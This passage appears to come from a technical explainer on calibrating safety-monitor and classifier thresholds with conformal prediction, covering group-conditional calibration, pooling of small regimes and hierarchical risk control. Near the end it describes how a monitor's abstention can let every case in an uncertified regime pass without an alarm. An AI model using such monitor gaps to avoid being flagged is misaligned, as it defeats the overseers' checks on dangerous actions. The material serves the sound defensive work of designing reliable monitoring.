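One repair is to calibrate each threshold on the cases the classifier assigns to that regime, instead of the cases truly in it. The thresholds become about 1.84 and 2.60, and the false positive rate is 5% among the cases assigned to each regime, including those assigned by mistake. But the rate is about 3% among cases truly in A and 7% among cases truly in B. The repair also depends on the classifier making the same mistakes in use as during calibration.

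*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) allows a case to belong partly to several groups. If a classifier gives a prompt a 70% chance of being medical and a 30% chance of being legal, the prompt counts towards both groups in those proportions when the method fits its thresholds. The guarantee holds for the true groups only if the membership probabilities are right. It is then approximate, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases per group. In tests on income prediction and toxic comment detection, the method kept error rates closer to the target across groups than the alternatives did.

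When it is unclear which regime applies, no threshold minimizes both false alarms and missed harmful requests. The higher threshold flags fewer benign users but misses more harmful requests.

Calibrating by patient group can also require sensitive information about each patient, as Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*. They propose a method that uses random groupings and keeps the overall guarantee while narrowing the differences between groups.

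### Pooling small regimes

Twenty benign cases from a regime are enough for conformal calibration to guarantee an average false positive rate of at most 5%, but the resulting threshold is very uncertain. The threshold is the highest of the 20 scores, and the 90% range for its true false positive rate is 0.3% to 13.9%. Pooling the regime with seven others of the same size gives 160 cases and narrows the range to about 2.5% to 8.1%, but it introduces bias if the regimes' benign scores differ. If one of the eight has benign scores half a standard deviation higher than the rest, the shared threshold gives it a false positive rate of about 11%, and more data from all eight won't lower that rate.

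Partial pooling is a compromise between one threshold for everything and one for every regime. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) tests a version that filters false claims out of language models' answers. The researchers divided the data in 24 ways, sorted the groups into eight clusters with similar score distributions, and set one threshold per cluster. Over 100 repetitions, separate thresholds kept each group close to its target on average but varied widely between repetitions. The clustered thresholds missed the target slightly but varied much less. An operator calibrates only once, so a small known bias may be better than a threshold that is right only on average.

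*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* groups questions in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below, and difficulty levels within each subject. The method sets a threshold for every group with enough data and applies a Bonferroni correction across the tree. For each question, it first compares the model's confidence with the threshold for the most specific group. If that group has no certified threshold, or the model isn't confident enough to pass it, the method tries the next level up.

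The questions that move up are harder than average, because the lower levels have already accepted the easy ones. A threshold fitted to all the questions at the upper level would let through too many errors, so the method fits it only to those the lower levels didn't accept. For certification with a 10% error limit, 95% confidence and a tree of five groups, a group needs at least 44 answered calibration questions with no errors.

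### What happens when no threshold qualifies

If a question fails at every level of the tree, the model abstains. This made the method safe but too cautious. When the mix of groups shifted, an ordinary single threshold broke the error limit in up to 47% of trials. In 500 trials with Qwen3-4B on science questions without such a shift, the tree method never broke the limit, but the model answered only 48% of the questions, compared with 85% under a single threshold. Its error rate was 1.8%, far below the permitted 10%, so many of the abstentions were unnecessary. The difficulty levels came from the model's own confidence, the same score that the thresholds act on, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with regimes defined another way.

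When Gao's procedure abstains, it sets an infinite threshold, so every case passes without an alarm. This is riskier than abstention by a question-answering model, which simply gives no answer and usually does no harm. An operator who relies on the monitor to stop dangerous actions may prefer to send every case in an uncertified regime to a reviewer by default. If uncertified regimes supply 3% of 100,000 daily cases, reviewers have to read 3,000 cases a day. Because they read all of them, not only those with high scores, the benign cases they confirm are also a fair sample for certifying a threshold. A 1% limit requires at least 299 benign cases in a regime, and the first day's reviews would more than cover that minimum if the cases are independent and mostly benign.
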